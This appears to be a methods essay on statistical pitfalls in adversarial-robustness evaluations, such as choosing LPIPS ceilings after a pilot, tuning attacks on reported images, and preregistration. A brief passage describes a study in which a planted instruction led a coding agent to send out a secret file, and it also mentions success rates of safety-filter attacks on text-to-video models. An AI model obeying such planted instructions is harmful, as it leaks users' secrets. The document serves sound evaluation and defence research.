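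Altman (1998), in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, warned that searching for an "optimal" cutpoint gives a false positive rate of around 40% instead of 5%. One study he criticised had reported p-values of 0.0224 and 0.0028 for two markers. Correcting for the search raised them to 0.29 and 0.06, neither of which would normally count as significant.

The 40% comes from a different test and doesn't carry over directly to LPIPS, but choosing the ceiling by p-value would also push the error above 29% with LPIPS. At a ceiling where 10% of attacks succeed, a gap of 8.3 points is significant, compared with 13.9 points where half succeed. Someone looking for the lowest p-value can take advantage of the ceilings that require a smaller gap, which isn't possible when looking for the widest gap.

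The practice is still common enough that Donnini, Bellan and colleagues (2026) demonstrated it on purpose in *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma*. An earlier study had used an unspecified threshold to link the activity of a gene to survival in brain cancer. Donnini and colleagues searched for the best cutpoint and found that patients above it died at 1.83 times the rate of the others (p = 0.004). The result was no longer significant after they corrected for the search. When they treated the gene's activity as a continuous measurement and combined three groups of patients, the ratio was 1.11 (confidence interval 0.77 to 1.61), which is consistent with no effect.

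The most detailed measurements concern the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that doctors use to screen for depression. A higher score suggests more severe symptoms, and a clinic refers people at or above a cutoff for further assessment. Sensitivity is the share of people with depression whom the questionnaire flags, and specificity is the share of people without depression whom it doesn't flag. A lower cutoff raises sensitivity and reduces specificity.

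Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, combined data from 100 studies with 44,503 participants, of whom 4,541 had major depression. They treated this collection as the whole population, so they knew the true best cutoff, defined as the one with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. It was 8, with a sensitivity of 80.4% and a specificity of 82.0%.

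They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes, treating each sample as a separate study. In each sample, they picked the cutoff that worked best and compared its sensitivity with the population's 80.4%. They also calculated each sample's sensitivity with the cutoff fixed at 8.

| Participants per sample | Average error in sensitivity with the sample's own best cutoff | Average error with the cutoff fixed at 8 |
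|---|---|---|
| 100 | +6.4 points | −0.8 points |
| 200 | +4.9 points | +0.2 points |
| 500 | +2.2 points | +0.1 points |
| 1,000 | +1.8 points | −0.1 points |

Choosing the cutoff on the same data used to measure sensitivity overstated sensitivity at every sample size, and fixing the cutoff in advance removed nearly all of the error. Specificity stayed within one point of the true value on average. The error in sensitivity was probably larger because only about 10% of participants had depression. A sample of 100 contained about ten such people, so one or two unusual scores could move the best cutoff.

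Part of the error comes from moving along the curve, since a lower cutoff really does catch more cases. But estimated sensitivity was too high on average even in the samples where the chosen cutoff was 8, the correct one, and in those samples the error came from chance alone. An evaluator choosing an LPIPS ceiling can likewise move along the success curve or take advantage of random deviations from it.

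The errors shouldn't be the same size with LPIPS. Raising the ceiling never lowers the success rate, and no second measure, like specificity, limits how high the evaluator sets it. An evaluator who wants a high success rate can therefore inflate it by much more than six points.

The chosen cutoffs also varied widely, from 2 to 21 in samples of 100 people and from 5 to 11 even in samples of 1,000. Levis and colleagues note that researchers often read such differences as evidence that different groups of patients need different cutoffs. Here, every sample came from the same population, so all of the variation came from chance and small samples. If each research group picked its own LPIPS ceiling from a small pilot, the ceilings would vary in the same way, and someone might wrongly conclude that each model or dataset needs its own ceiling.

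Thiele and Hirschfeld (2020) wrote the software package *cutpointr* to deal with these problems. It can smooth the curve before choosing a cutoff, which makes the choice less sensitive to a few unusual cases. It can also repeat the selection on many resampled versions of the data to estimate how well the chosen cutoff would do on new cases. An evaluator could use the same techniques on a success curve. Doing so would correct for chance, but the ceiling would still be based on the attack's results and not on what people can see.

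### Selection without fishing

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths*, using examples from psychology, that the usual p-values are invalid even when a researcher runs only one test, if they would have run a different one had the data come out differently. They distinguish this from "fishing", in which a researcher runs many tests and reports the best, and argue that it is common and needs no dishonesty. The same problem arises when an evaluator looks at the pilot, makes one sensible choice of ceiling and calculates one success rate, if different pilot results would have led them to choose another ceiling.

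For example, they discuss two studies of the menstrual cycle from the same psychology journal in the same year. One treated days 6 to 14 as the fertile period and compared them with all other days. The other compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. Both found statistically significant effects, and neither had registered its rules in advance. Either set of rules could pass for standard practice, so each team could have switched to the other set without feeling it was making a choice.

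The same thing can easily happen with an LPIPS ceiling. Suppose an evaluator starts with 0.05 in mind, and the attack succeeds on only 1 of 50 pilot images. That seems surprisingly low, so they look at some altered images with an LPIPS of about 0.1, find the changes hard to see, and raise the ceiling to 0.1. Each step is reasonable. But if the attack had succeeded on 30 images at 0.05, the evaluator would have had no reason to look at images with a higher LPIPS, and the ceiling would have stayed at 0.05. Because evaluators reconsider the ceiling only when the success rate is low, the reported rates drift upwards.

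If an attack succeeds more often than expected, an evaluator who wants to show that a defence works might inspect the successful images closely, notice faint noise in some of them and lower the ceiling. They would have been less likely to look so closely if the defence had done well.

The 29% error rate from the comparison of two models also applies to an evaluator who looks at the two curves, picks the ceiling where they look furthest apart, and runs a single test there. That evaluator has the same error rate as someone who tests every ceiling and reports the best result.

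A 5% error rate is a claim about what would happen over many hypothetical repetitions of the study, so calculating it requires knowing which ceiling the evaluator would have used in each one. This means an evaluator can be criticised for what they would have done with other data. That may seem unfair, and Gelman and Loken admit that it is somewhat paradoxical.

A researcher might reply that the analysis naturally depends on the data, because a paper should report what it found. Gelman and Loken accept this if the researcher also gives up the claim that such a result would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Similarly, an evaluator who chose the ceiling after a pilot can describe the result as exploratory, explain how the pilot led to the ceiling, and test that ceiling on new images before drawing conclusions. If the evaluator moved the ceiling because changes at 0.1 are hard to see,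 a visibility study can confirm that independently of the success rate.

The problem is smaller when effects and samples are large. If one model fails on 90% of images and another on 5% at every plausible ceiling, the choice of ceiling barely matters. The problem is worst when the success curve is steep near the candidate ceilings or when two curves are close together.

### A pilot that missed its threshold

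A pilot from August 2026 shows how an evaluator can handle a disappointing result. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked DeepSeek-OCR, a model that converts page images into text. The attacker could see only the text the model returned. In the untargeted version, the attacker tried to make that text as different as possible from the model's original transcription, with a pixel budget of 8/255.

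They scored the similarity of the two texts from 0 to 1 and counted an attack as a success if the model returned some text and the similarity was 0.05 or lower. This threshold applies to how badly the model fails, not to how much the image changes, so it isn't an LPIPS ceiling. But an evaluator can loosen it after a pilot in the same way.

Sun and colleagues set the 0.05 threshold in advance. All nine pages they completed in the untargeted pilot missed it, and they reported a success rate of 0 out of 9. Alongside it, they published a curve of the success rate at every other threshold, so readers could see how much the result depended on 0.05.

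Sun and colleagues had an obvious incentive to relax the threshold. On a separate demonstration page, the attack sent the model into a loop that increased its output from 7,775 characters to 27,411. The similarity fell to 0.0571, so a threshold of 0.06 would have made this a success. They presented the page as an example of how the model can fail but excluded it from the success rate. They also did not claim that the attack works in general before finishing their planned larger evaluation.

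Zero successes on nine pages is consistent with a true success rate of up to 28% (exact one-sided 95% bound), so the result doesn't show that the model is safe. If Sun and colleagues had raised the threshold until a few pages passed, the new rate would have been just as imprecise, and readers would also have had to wonder how they picked it.

### Publishing the whole curve

If the evaluator publishes the entire success curve, readers can choose their own ceiling, so the evaluator's choice may seem not to matter. Levis and colleagues similarly recommend that depression screening studies report accuracy at every cutoff, not only the best one.

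The curve needs a margin of error that remains valid whichever ceiling the reader picks. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality provides one. In the form that *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) uses, with $N$ images and an accepted error probability of $\delta$, the band extends above and below the measured curve by

$$\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true curve lies inside the band at every ceiling at once. Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved the first version of this guarantee in 1956, and Massart found the best possible constant, the 2 inside the logarithm, in 1990. *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (Reeve, 2024) gives this history and a simpler proof.

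For 200 images and 95% confidence, $\Delta$ is 9.6 percentage points. At a single fixed ceiling with a success rate near 50%, the margin is 6.9 points. The extra 2.7 points allow the evaluator to choose the ceiling later. The evaluator would need about 385 images to get a 6.9-point margin across the whole band.

In the earlier example with 45 successes out of 200, the band runs from 12.9% to 32.1% at that ceiling, while the Wilson interval for a ceiling fixed in advance runs from 17.3% to 28.8%. The band remains valid even if someone studied the curve and picked the ceiling that suited them best.

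The band has the same width everywhere, so it is imprecise at low success rates. If an attack succeeds on 1% of 200 images, the band extends up to 10.6%. Reeve's version adapts to the part of the curve being examined. Suppose an evaluator decides in advance to look only at ceilings up to 0.05, and the true success rate there never exceeds 5%. With 200 images, there is at most a 5% chance that the measured curve rises more than 4.2 points above the true one anywhere in that range. The corresponding one-sided margin for the whole curve is 8.7 points.

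The band around the whole curve accounts for random sampling error at any ceiling chosen later, but it doesn't show which ceiling answers the question. In the example with success rates of 8%, 30% and 55%, the 95% band for 200 images runs from 0% to 17.6% at a ceiling of 0.04 and from 45.4% to 64.6% at 0.15. The ranges are far apart because the two ceilings allow different attacks. To learn how often the attack works without people noticing, a reader also needs evidence about what people notice, which the success curve doesn't contain.

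Most readers also won't study the curve. They will remember the one percentage in the abstract, which depends on a chosen ceiling. If the evaluator chose that ceiling because of the result it gave, a careful reader can discover this from the curve, but the headline percentage is still misleading.

Publishing the curve works best for an attack that ran without a ceiling. If the attack searched within a ceiling that the evaluator chose after the pilot, the curve stops at that ceiling and, as described earlier, may understate the success rate at lower ceilings. A reader who prefers a different ceiling would need a new run.

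## Tuning attack settings on the images that are reported

After fixing the LPIPS ceiling, an evaluator still has to choose the attack settings, such as the step size, number of steps, restarts, loss and pixel budget. Two common pieces of advice about this seem to conflict, but both are right because they concern different claims. Security researchers recommend tuning the attack as hard as possible, because a weak attack makes any model look safe. Statisticians warn against choosing settings on the same images that supply the final result, because the settings that score best on those images do so partly by luck.

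### How weak settings overstate robustness

Carlini and colleagues warn that different settings can change an attack's success rate by an order of magnitude. The default settings of a well-known attack aren't enough, because its developers tuned them against older defences. Carlini and colleagues suggest starting from about ten random points, and doubling the number of steps to check that the success rate doesn't rise. With a pixel budget of 8/255, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet usually stop improving within 100 to 1,000 steps, but attacks on some defences have needed a million. Few real attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so an evaluator who is unsure should pick the stronger setting. Under an LPIPS ceiling, the stronger setting is the one with the higher ASR(τ), even if its raw success rate is lower.

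Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, measured how much default settings can understate an attack's strength. They ran four common attacks on nine defended CIFAR-10 models, using the default settings from public software libraries, and kept the best result for each model. They then used their tool, A³, to search automatically for better settings for the same four attacks. They measured robust accuracy, the share of images that a model still labels correctly under attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack. Five of the nine models show the range of results.

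| Defence | Robust accuracy with default settings | With searched settings | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on adversarial images | 47.1% | 47.0% | 0.1 |
| JPEG compression plus a layer that obscures gradients | 35.9% | 30.3% | 5.6 |
| A group of networks trained to differ from one another | 35.0% | 17.3% | 17.7 |
| Keeping only the strongest responses in each layer | 25.4% | 14.7% | 10.7 |
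| A separate detector for adversarial images | 6.6% | 6.6% | 0.0 |

The average drop over all nine models was 5.5 percentage points, and the largest was 17.7. The searched attacks typically took more than 60 steps, each about a tenth of the pixel budget, while the default attacks took 40 steps, each a fortieth of the budget. With the defaults, a pixel value that starts at its original level can reach the limit only if all 40 steps go in the same direction.

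A³ can also search over more attacks and loss functions. Yao and colleagues compared this full version with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks with fixed settings, on 24 defences. For ten, A³ lowered robust accuracy by a further 3 to 51 points. But for five leading models trained on adversarial images, the largest further drop was less than a tenth of a point. An evaluator can't know beforehand how much difference the search will make for a given model.

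Sometimes the choice of software library decides the settings. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Cinà, Pintor and colleagues benchmarked 102 attacks on nine models, scoring each by how close it came to the best result from all the attacks combined, across a range of pixel budgets. On CIFAR-10, one library's version of APGD, the self-adjusting form of PGD, scored 90.9%, while another's scored 26%. Cinà and colleagues say such gaps often come from small details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss.

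Researchers still borrow attack settings from earlier work. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), which tests a method for spotting adversarial images, chose its attack settings "following common practice" and left one well-known attack at its default confidence level. Common settings make methods easier to compare, and using them doesn't mean that the results are wrong. But a new detector may call for different settings, and readers can't tell how much tuning them would have changed the results.

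### Testing the attack with a planted adversarial image

When an attack fails, either the model is robust or the attack is too weak. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) tells these apart by running the attack on a model known to be vulnerable.

They keep the whole network except its last layer. For each test image, they typically make 999 randomly altered copies well inside the pixel budget and one copy at its limit. They then train a new last layer that gives the copy at the limit one label and all the others, including the original, a different label. The copy at the limit is now an adversarial image, so a good attack should find it or another one nearby. They run the original attack on this modified network and require it to succeed on at least 95% of the test images. They also try a similar number of random changes,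 because if random guessing does as well, the test is too easy.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied this to the evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. In one case, the original attack found an adversarial image in only 4% of the tests, and a coding mistake caused part of the network to keep changing during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the mistake and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed every test, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less. They made both changes together, so the fall can't be attributed to the settings alone.

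Passing the test doesn't prove that an attack is strong. The two evaluations that passed were also flawed. One ran a sound attack with the wrong labels, an error this test can't detect, and the test was too easy for the other.

All 13 evaluations used an L-infinity budget, but the idea should also work with LPIPS. An evaluator could add noise to a copy of the image until its LPIPS distance from the original is just below the ceiling, then modify the network so that the copy is adversarial. If the attack can't find an adversarial image for the modified network, a low ASR(τ) on the original network is weak evidence of robustness.

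### The best of 20 settings

Suppose an evaluator follows the advice to tune and tries 20 settings on 50 eligible images. Each setting has a true ASR(τ) of 20%, meaning that it would succeed on 20% of a very large collection of similar images, and whether one setting succeeds on an image is independent of whether another does.

A typical setting succeeds on 10 of the 50 images, but some do better by luck. On average, the best of the 20 settings succeeds on 15.5 images, or 31%. If the evaluator reports only this setting, it will look about 1.5 times as effective as it is.

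The usual confidence interval doesn't correct for this. In 47% of such searches, the best setting succeeds on at least 16 images, and its 95% Wilson interval then lies entirely above the true 20%. With a single setting chosen in advance, this happens 3% of the time.

The excess grows slowly with the number of settings and shrinks as the number of images grows.

| Settings tried | Average result of the best setting on 50 images | On 500 images |
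|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 27% | 22% |
| 20 | 31% | 23% |
| 100 | 35% | 25% |

In practice the excess is usually smaller, because settings tend to succeed on the same images. Some images lie close to the model's boundary between two labels, so almost any setting succeeds on them, while no setting succeeds on others. If every setting succeeded on exactly the same images, all 20 would have the same success rate and choosing the best would produce no excess. If every pair of settings has the same correlation $\rho$, the excess is multiplied by about $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.75 halves it, and the best of the 20 settings then shows a success rate of about 25%.

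Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, give some idea of how much settings overlap. They ran attacks with eight settings and five repetitions, and kept the smallest adversarial change for each image. Using one setting instead of eight reduced performance by only about 4%. Using one setting and one repetition reduced it by 15% to 19%.

To report how well one fixed setting works, an evaluator should choose it on some images and measure it on others. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) chose all its attack settings on a separate set of data. In the example with 20 settings, the chosen setting would average 20% on held-out images, whatever the correlation. If the evaluator then changes the setting because of that result, those images are no longer held out.

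### What tuning on the test images can prove

The 31% overstates how well the winning setting would work on new images. It also understates how vulnerable the 50 images are to an attacker who tries all 20 settings on each one. Each image has a chance of $0.8^{20}$, or about 1%, of surviving every setting, so this attacker would fool the model on about 99% of the images.

If a model is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same image, anyone can verify an adversarial image by running the model on it and measuring its LPIPS distance from the original. The result is the same whether the evaluator found the image on the first attempt or the thousandth. The number of original images for which at least one attempt succeeded within the ceiling is therefore a valid lower bound on how many of them are vulnerable within it, even if the evaluator tuned the attack on those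 same images.

*AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark in which language models write attacks on published defences, takes this approach. It recommends that the language model repeatedly improve its attack by running it on the current set of images. It then measures how many of its 1,000 altered images the defence still labels correctly. A better attack found this way reveals weaknesses the defence already had.

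The lower bound also applies to new images if the test images are a random sample and the evaluator fixed the ceiling separately. Suppose the attack fools the model on 16 of 50 images. At least 16 of the 50 are then vulnerable. If the evaluator knew the true number, they could use it to calculate a lower confidence limit for the share of all similar images that are vulnerable. Using 16 instead can only lower that limit, which makes it more cautious. The one-sided 95% Wilson limit is about 22%. This is a valid lower limit on the share of images that some attack could exploit, but the setting that produced the 16 successes may work on only 20%. The same reasoning gives no upper limit, because a stronger attack might succeed on more images.

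Some evaluators want to estimate how often an attacker succeeds by trying a particular list of settings on each image. This works if the evaluator writes the list before running it and counts an image as a success if any setting works. The ordinary Wilson interval then applies. The report has to state how many settings were tried, because the success rate depends on that number. In the example, it is 20% with one setting, 67% with five and 99% with 20. If the evaluator adds a setting after seeing which images the attack failed on, the result is still a lower bound on vulnerability, but estimating how well the longer list works on new images requires held-out images.

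### Models with random outputs

A success may not repeat if the model's output is random. Some defended classifiers, for example, add fresh noise to each image before labelling it. If an altered image fools such a classifier 10% of the time, an evaluator who submits it 20 times has an 88% chance of seeing at least one success. Counting that image as a reliable success would overstate how well the attack works. Random starting points for an attack on a deterministic model don't cause this problem, because an image that fools the model once will fool it every time.

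Generative models have the same problem. They usually start from random noise, which depends on a number called the seed. In *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how much reusing a seed can inflate a success rate when testing safety filters for text-to-video models. In an early run with 60 test cases, they scored 13 candidate prompts per case on one seed, kept the best, and measured a 46.7% success rate on that same seed.

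They then measured success on four held-out seeds, this time with 123 cases and prompts they had selected using two other seeds. The success rate was 7.5% per generated video, and 21.1% of the cases succeeded on at least one of the four seeds.

| | Searched prompts | Prompts without a search |
|---|---|---|
| Early run, on the seed used for selection | 46.7% | 11.7% |
| Per generated video, on held-out seeds | 7.5% | 5.3% |
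| At least one success over four held-out seeds | 21.1% | 13.8% |

Selection probably doesn't explain the whole drop from 46.7% to 7.5%. The success rate also fell for prompts without a search, from 11.7% to 5.3%, so the early run may have had easier cases or a lucky seed. But the advantage of searching shrank from 35 points to about two, which is hard to explain without selection. Over the four held-out seeds, the difference between 21.1% and 13.8% was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

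Cao and colleagues compare their result with a simple formula. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With $p$ at 7.5%, this gives 63.8% for 13 attempts, well above the 46.7% in the early run. For four attempts it gives 26.8%, compared with the measured 21.1%.

The formula gives higher figures because it assumes every case is equally easy. In the extreme case where 7.5% of cases succeed on every attempt and the rest never do, the average success rate per attempt is 7.5%, and the share of cases with at least one success stays at 7.5% however many attempts are made. Extra attempts help most when successes are spread evenly over the cases.

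In the study, the success rate per video was 16.3% in one category (52 cases) and 1.1% in the other (71 cases). Applying the formula to each category separately and combining the results gives 24% for four attempts, which closes about half of the gap. Differences between cases within a category could account for the rest. The same calculation for 13 attempts gives about 46%, close to the early run's 46.7%, but this match is partly luck, since the early run used fewer cases and a different version of the search.

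To account for random outputs when attacking a noisy image classifier, the evaluator would finish the search, save the altered image, check that its LPIPS is within the ceiling, and submit that same image several more times with fresh seeds. The report can give the success rate per attempt, which suits an attacker with one chance, and the share of images with at least one success in a stated number of attempts, which suits an attacker who can keep resubmitting. Carlini and colleagues also recommend averaging over several random draws during the attack itself, which favours changes that still work on new draws.

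### Giving each model the same tuning effort

Tuning can also distort a comparison between two models. Suppose they are equally vulnerable, but the evaluator tries 20 settings on the first and one on the second. With the numbers from the earlier example, the attack's measured success rate would average 31% on the first model and 20% on the second. The evaluator may not notice the difference in effort. For example, someone who proposes a defence might debug the attack on an undefended model until it works well, then run it once on the defended one.

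Using identical settings for both models doesn't solve this. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, the defence with JPEG compression and the group of networks looked about equally robust under default settings, at 35.9% and 35.0%. After a separate search for each, they were 13 points apart. Brendel and colleagues found that a widely used L2 attack lost a further 16% of its performance when it had to use the same setting on every model. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) built 576 attacks by recombining parts of known ones, and found that the best attack depended on the data, the limit on the attacker, and whether the model had trained on adversarial images.

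It is fairer to give each model the same search, with the same candidate settings, tuning images and amount of computation, and let the search choose a different setting for each. Cinà and colleagues measure computation by counting how often an attack runs the model forwards to get an output and backwards to get a gradient. This count is more informative than the number of settings or steps, because one attack may restart many times within a single run. They point out that attacks with internal restarts or extra tuning have an unfair advantage when computation is not equal, so equalizing it also helps when comparing two attacks on one model.

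Even when two models are attacked with equal effort, that effort can be too little for one of them. Yao and colleagues tested a defence that combines training on adversarial images with keeping only the strongest responses in each layer. Its robust accuracy was 63.56% when each attack had one second per image, but 17.70% when each had 30 seconds. Comparing models at one second would have made this defence look far stronger than it was. The evaluator should therefore plot success rate against computation for each model and extend both searches until both curves level off.

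The final comparison should then use the same held-out images for both models. Even with equal effort, the search may by chance have produced better results on one model than on the other, and new images remove that advantage.

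## Planning the pilot, recording changes and judging a published result

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by making decisions in a fixed order.

1. Write down the exact LPIPS calculation, the ceiling, what counts as a success, which images are eligible, the main comparison and a limit on how much tuning to do. Store the document somewhere that records the date and prevents later edits, such as the Open Science Framework, a public website for research plans. This is a preregistration.
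2. Set aside some images at random for the pilot. Keep closely related pictures, such as two frames of the same video, on the same side of the split.
3. Run the attack on the pilot images.
4. Choose the attack settings on those images, within the tuning limit.
5. Freeze the code, the settings and the list of held-out images. One way is to publish a hash of the files, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits them.
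6. Attack the held-out images once.
7. Report the success rate at the registered ceiling first and the success curve second.

This produces two dated records, one before the pilot and one after it. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposed a similar arrangement for models that predict outcomes from data. Researchers would register the problem, the metric and any thresholds before training, then the details of the model before testing, and would use the test data only once. For an attack, the ceiling belongs in the first record and the settings in the second.

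### What the pilot may decide

A pilot should look for bugs, because held-out images often won't reveal them. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) tested this with language models. They inserted known defects one at a time into the harness, which is everything around a model that affects its score, such as the prompts, the token limits and the code that reads its answers. Fresh questions reproduced the distorted score in 9 of the 20 cases they could assess. In seven of the nine, the size of the distortion followed largely from the study's design, so the count doesn't show how often bugs survive in general. The same thing can still happen with images, because code that measures LPIPS wrongly in the pilot will also measure it wrongly on new images.

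Checks with known answers work better. The LPIPS distance between an image and itself should be zero. An eligible image that the attack has not changed should count as a failure. An attack with no limit should succeed on every image.

The pilot can also show how long the attack takes. At 100 seconds per image, attacking 500 images on two models takes about 28 hours.

It can help to set the sample size too. Suppose the main comparison is between two models attacked on the same images. Let $d$ be the gap in success rates that the evaluator wants to be able to detect, and $q$ the share of images on which the attack fools exactly one of the models. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, the number of images needed is about

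$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{q} + 0.84\sqrt{q - d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}$$

The evaluator needs about 230 images to detect a gap of 10 percentage points if $q$ is 30%, and about 390 if $q$ is 50%. The pilot gives a rough estimate of $q$, so rounding $q$ up is safer.

Sometimes the pilot shows that the study can't be as precise as planned. In the last of their four studies, Xu and Chen used an automatic search to find better prompts, and the pilot showed that results varied a lot from one search to the next. They settled on five searches per condition and described their conclusions about the search as only indicative.

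Researchers should not use the pilot to change the ceiling or the rule for success, even if they leave the held-out images untouched. Hofman and colleagues give an example in which researchers predicted reposts on social media, using the same data and model specification for two different tasks. They could predict whether a post would get at least ten reposts with nearly 100% accuracy, but they explained only about 35% of the variation in the number of reposts. Someone who tried both tasks during training could publish the more flattering result without misusing the test data.

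Evaluators shouldn't exclude images because of pilot results either. Suppose an attack succeeds on 20 of 50 pilot images and fails on all ten that are dark. Dropping the dark photographs would raise the rate from 40% to 50%, but the rate would then measure success only on bright photographs. Excluding files that won't open is fine, as long as the rule is applied before the attack.

An evaluator who expects to adjust something can register the rule for adjusting it in advance, as Vaccaro (2026) allows in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*. For an attack, the rule might be: "If doubling the number of steps raises the pilot success rate by more than one point, double it again, up to 1,600 steps."

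### A model entry

Here is a short preregistration for an invented comparison between a defended and an undefended classifier.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| LPIPS calculation | Official code, version 0.1; AlexNet with fitted weights; images at 224 by 224 pixels; colour values from −1 to 1 |
| Ceiling | 0.061, the 95th percentile of LPIPS between 500 photographs and the website's compressed copies, measured on 2 March before any attack |
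| Success | The saved 8-bit image gets a wrong label, and its unrounded LPIPS is at most 0.061 |
| Eligible images | Photographs that both classifiers label correctly before the attack |
| Split | 100 eligible images for the pilot and 400 held out, chosen at random |
| Attack | LPA with the standard LPIPS formula, run at ceilings of 0.03, 0.061, 0.12 and 0.25; keep the lowest successful LPIPS for each image |
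| Tuning limit | The same 20 candidate settings for each classifier, on pilot images only, with at most 1,000 steps per run; choose the setting with the highest ASR(0.061) |
| Crashes | Rerun once with the same settings; count a second crash as a failure |
| Main comparison | The difference in ASR(0.061) between the classifiers on the 400 held-out images, with a paired test at the 5% level |
| Secondary result | The success curve up to 0.25 for each classifier, with a 95% DKW band of 6.8 points either way |
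| Human check | Show 30 people a random sample of 50 successes next to the originals |
| Changes | Log the date, the reason and which results the evaluators had already seen |

The attack runs at four ceilings because a single run would not give a reliable success curve. With 400 images, the study has about an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap in attack success between the two classifiers, even if the attack fools only one of them on half of the images.

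### When the ceiling turns out to be a mistake

Suppose the pilot reveals that someone measured the 500 compressed photographs with VGG, although the plan specifies AlexNet. The 95th percentile with AlexNet is 0.048, so the registered ceiling of 0.061 is wrong. The evaluator should correct it openly, with an entry like this in the log:

> 14 March. We measured the compressed photographs with VGG by mistake. The same rule with AlexNet gives a ceiling of 0.048. We have seen success rates for the 100 pilot images and none for the held-out images.

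This reason doesn't depend on the success rate, since using the wrong network would be a mistake however often the attack succeeded. "The attack hardly ever succeeds at 0.061" would not be an acceptable reason.

The evaluator then reports both results, for example 31% at the registered ceiling of 0.061 and 24% at the corrected ceiling of 0.048, and labels the 24% exploratory. The corrected result may be the better measure, but readers can't tell whether the evaluator would have found the mistake if the pilot results had been more welcome. The evaluator can remove that doubt by registering 0.048 in a new plan and testing it on images that nobody has attacked. It also helps if someone who hasn't seen any success rates checks the LPIPS calculation.

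Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, reported results under two rules. They studied a coding agent that had to upload a status report while a planted instruction told it to send a secret file as well. Before one set of runs, they fixed the method for detecting leaked secrets. They later decoded the agent's messages more thoroughly and found three leaks that the fixed method had missed. The count of harmful runs rose from 5 to 6 out of 6 with no defence, and from 2 to 4 out of 6 with a guard that checked the agent's requests. They kept the original counts and printed the new ones beside them.

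Some changes don't need a second result. Xu and Chen allowed repairs to their code if they left the model's inputs, the scoring and the order of the runs unchanged, and a dry run reproduced the recorded hashes. Any other change needed a new registration. An evaluator using LPIPS could rescore a set of saved images after each repair and accept the repair if every distance and success stayed the same.

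### Two studies that changed along the way

Singh and Srinivasa repeatedly changed their first pilot. Their log runs from version 0.1 of the protocol, on 16 November 2026, to version 0.6. During the pilot, they widened the definition of harm to include any contact with an unauthorised server and later added another defence. They excluded eight runs because a bug had produced malformed web addresses, and 32 because of connection failures. They fixed the bug and repeated the affected runs. They write that the pilot "does not represent a single unchanged preregistered experiment".

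The next day, they froze the inputs for two new sets of 110 and 300 runs and started the runs eight seconds later. This fixed their definition of harm, but they had already explored the tasks, so they don't call the new runs a held-out test. The equivalent with LPIPS would be to fix the ceiling after a pilot and then attack the same images again.

Xu and Chen set stricter rules for the pilot of their fourth study, but broke the rule that no pilot result could change the hypotheses. On 1 November 2026, after the pilot, they added a comparison that the pilot's results had suggested and loosened one of the criteria for it. They dated these changes, admitted that the changes broke their rules, and registered the new plan two days later, before running the main study. Readers can therefore see which comparison the pilot shaped, and the main study still tested it on new data.

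Xu and Chen kept other rules even when their data didn't meet them. One pilot check required two scoring methods to disagree in at least 1% of decisions, but the methods disagreed in only 4 of 723, or 0.55%. Xu and Chen reported that the check had failed and did not change the threshold. In their third study, a dataset had 977 test questions when the rules required 1,000, so they used it only for exploratory results.

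The plan for the fourth study also required the researchers to log certain hashes before the main runs, and they did not. They disclosed this beforehand but did not class it as a deviation from the plan. Once the results were known, an independent review pointed out that it was a deviation under their own rules, and that any deviation made every result descriptive. They accepted this and withdrew the labels from five claims that had met their criteria. All 8,426 numbers in the analysis stayed the same. Withdrawing the labels was honest, but the rule was probably too strict, because it treated a missing hash like a change to the scoring. A plan can instead require evaluators to explain whether each deviation could have affected the main result.

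### Proposals for preregistering AI evaluations

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers a general protocol with six phases: goals, design, planning, data collection, analysis and conclusions. Evaluators register the plan at the end of the planning phase and run pilots afterwards, during data collection. If a pilot reveals a problem, they can adjust the plan and document the change, and they explain every deviation in the final report. This suits most parts of an attack evaluation, but the LPIPS ceiling needs a stricter rule, because an evaluator could document a new ceiling properly and still have chosen it for the success rate it produced.

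Vaccaro proposes a template for behavioural experiments in which AI agents replace human participants. Researchers fill in the exact model version, the full text of the prompts, the rules for excluding answers, and how many prompts and models they tried during piloting. To show why this matters, she ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

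Some economists doubt that preregistration is useful when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that it is more necessary for such experiments, because researchers can easily try many versions and report one. Changing an LPIPS ceiling is even easier, since the evaluator only has to recount the saved results.

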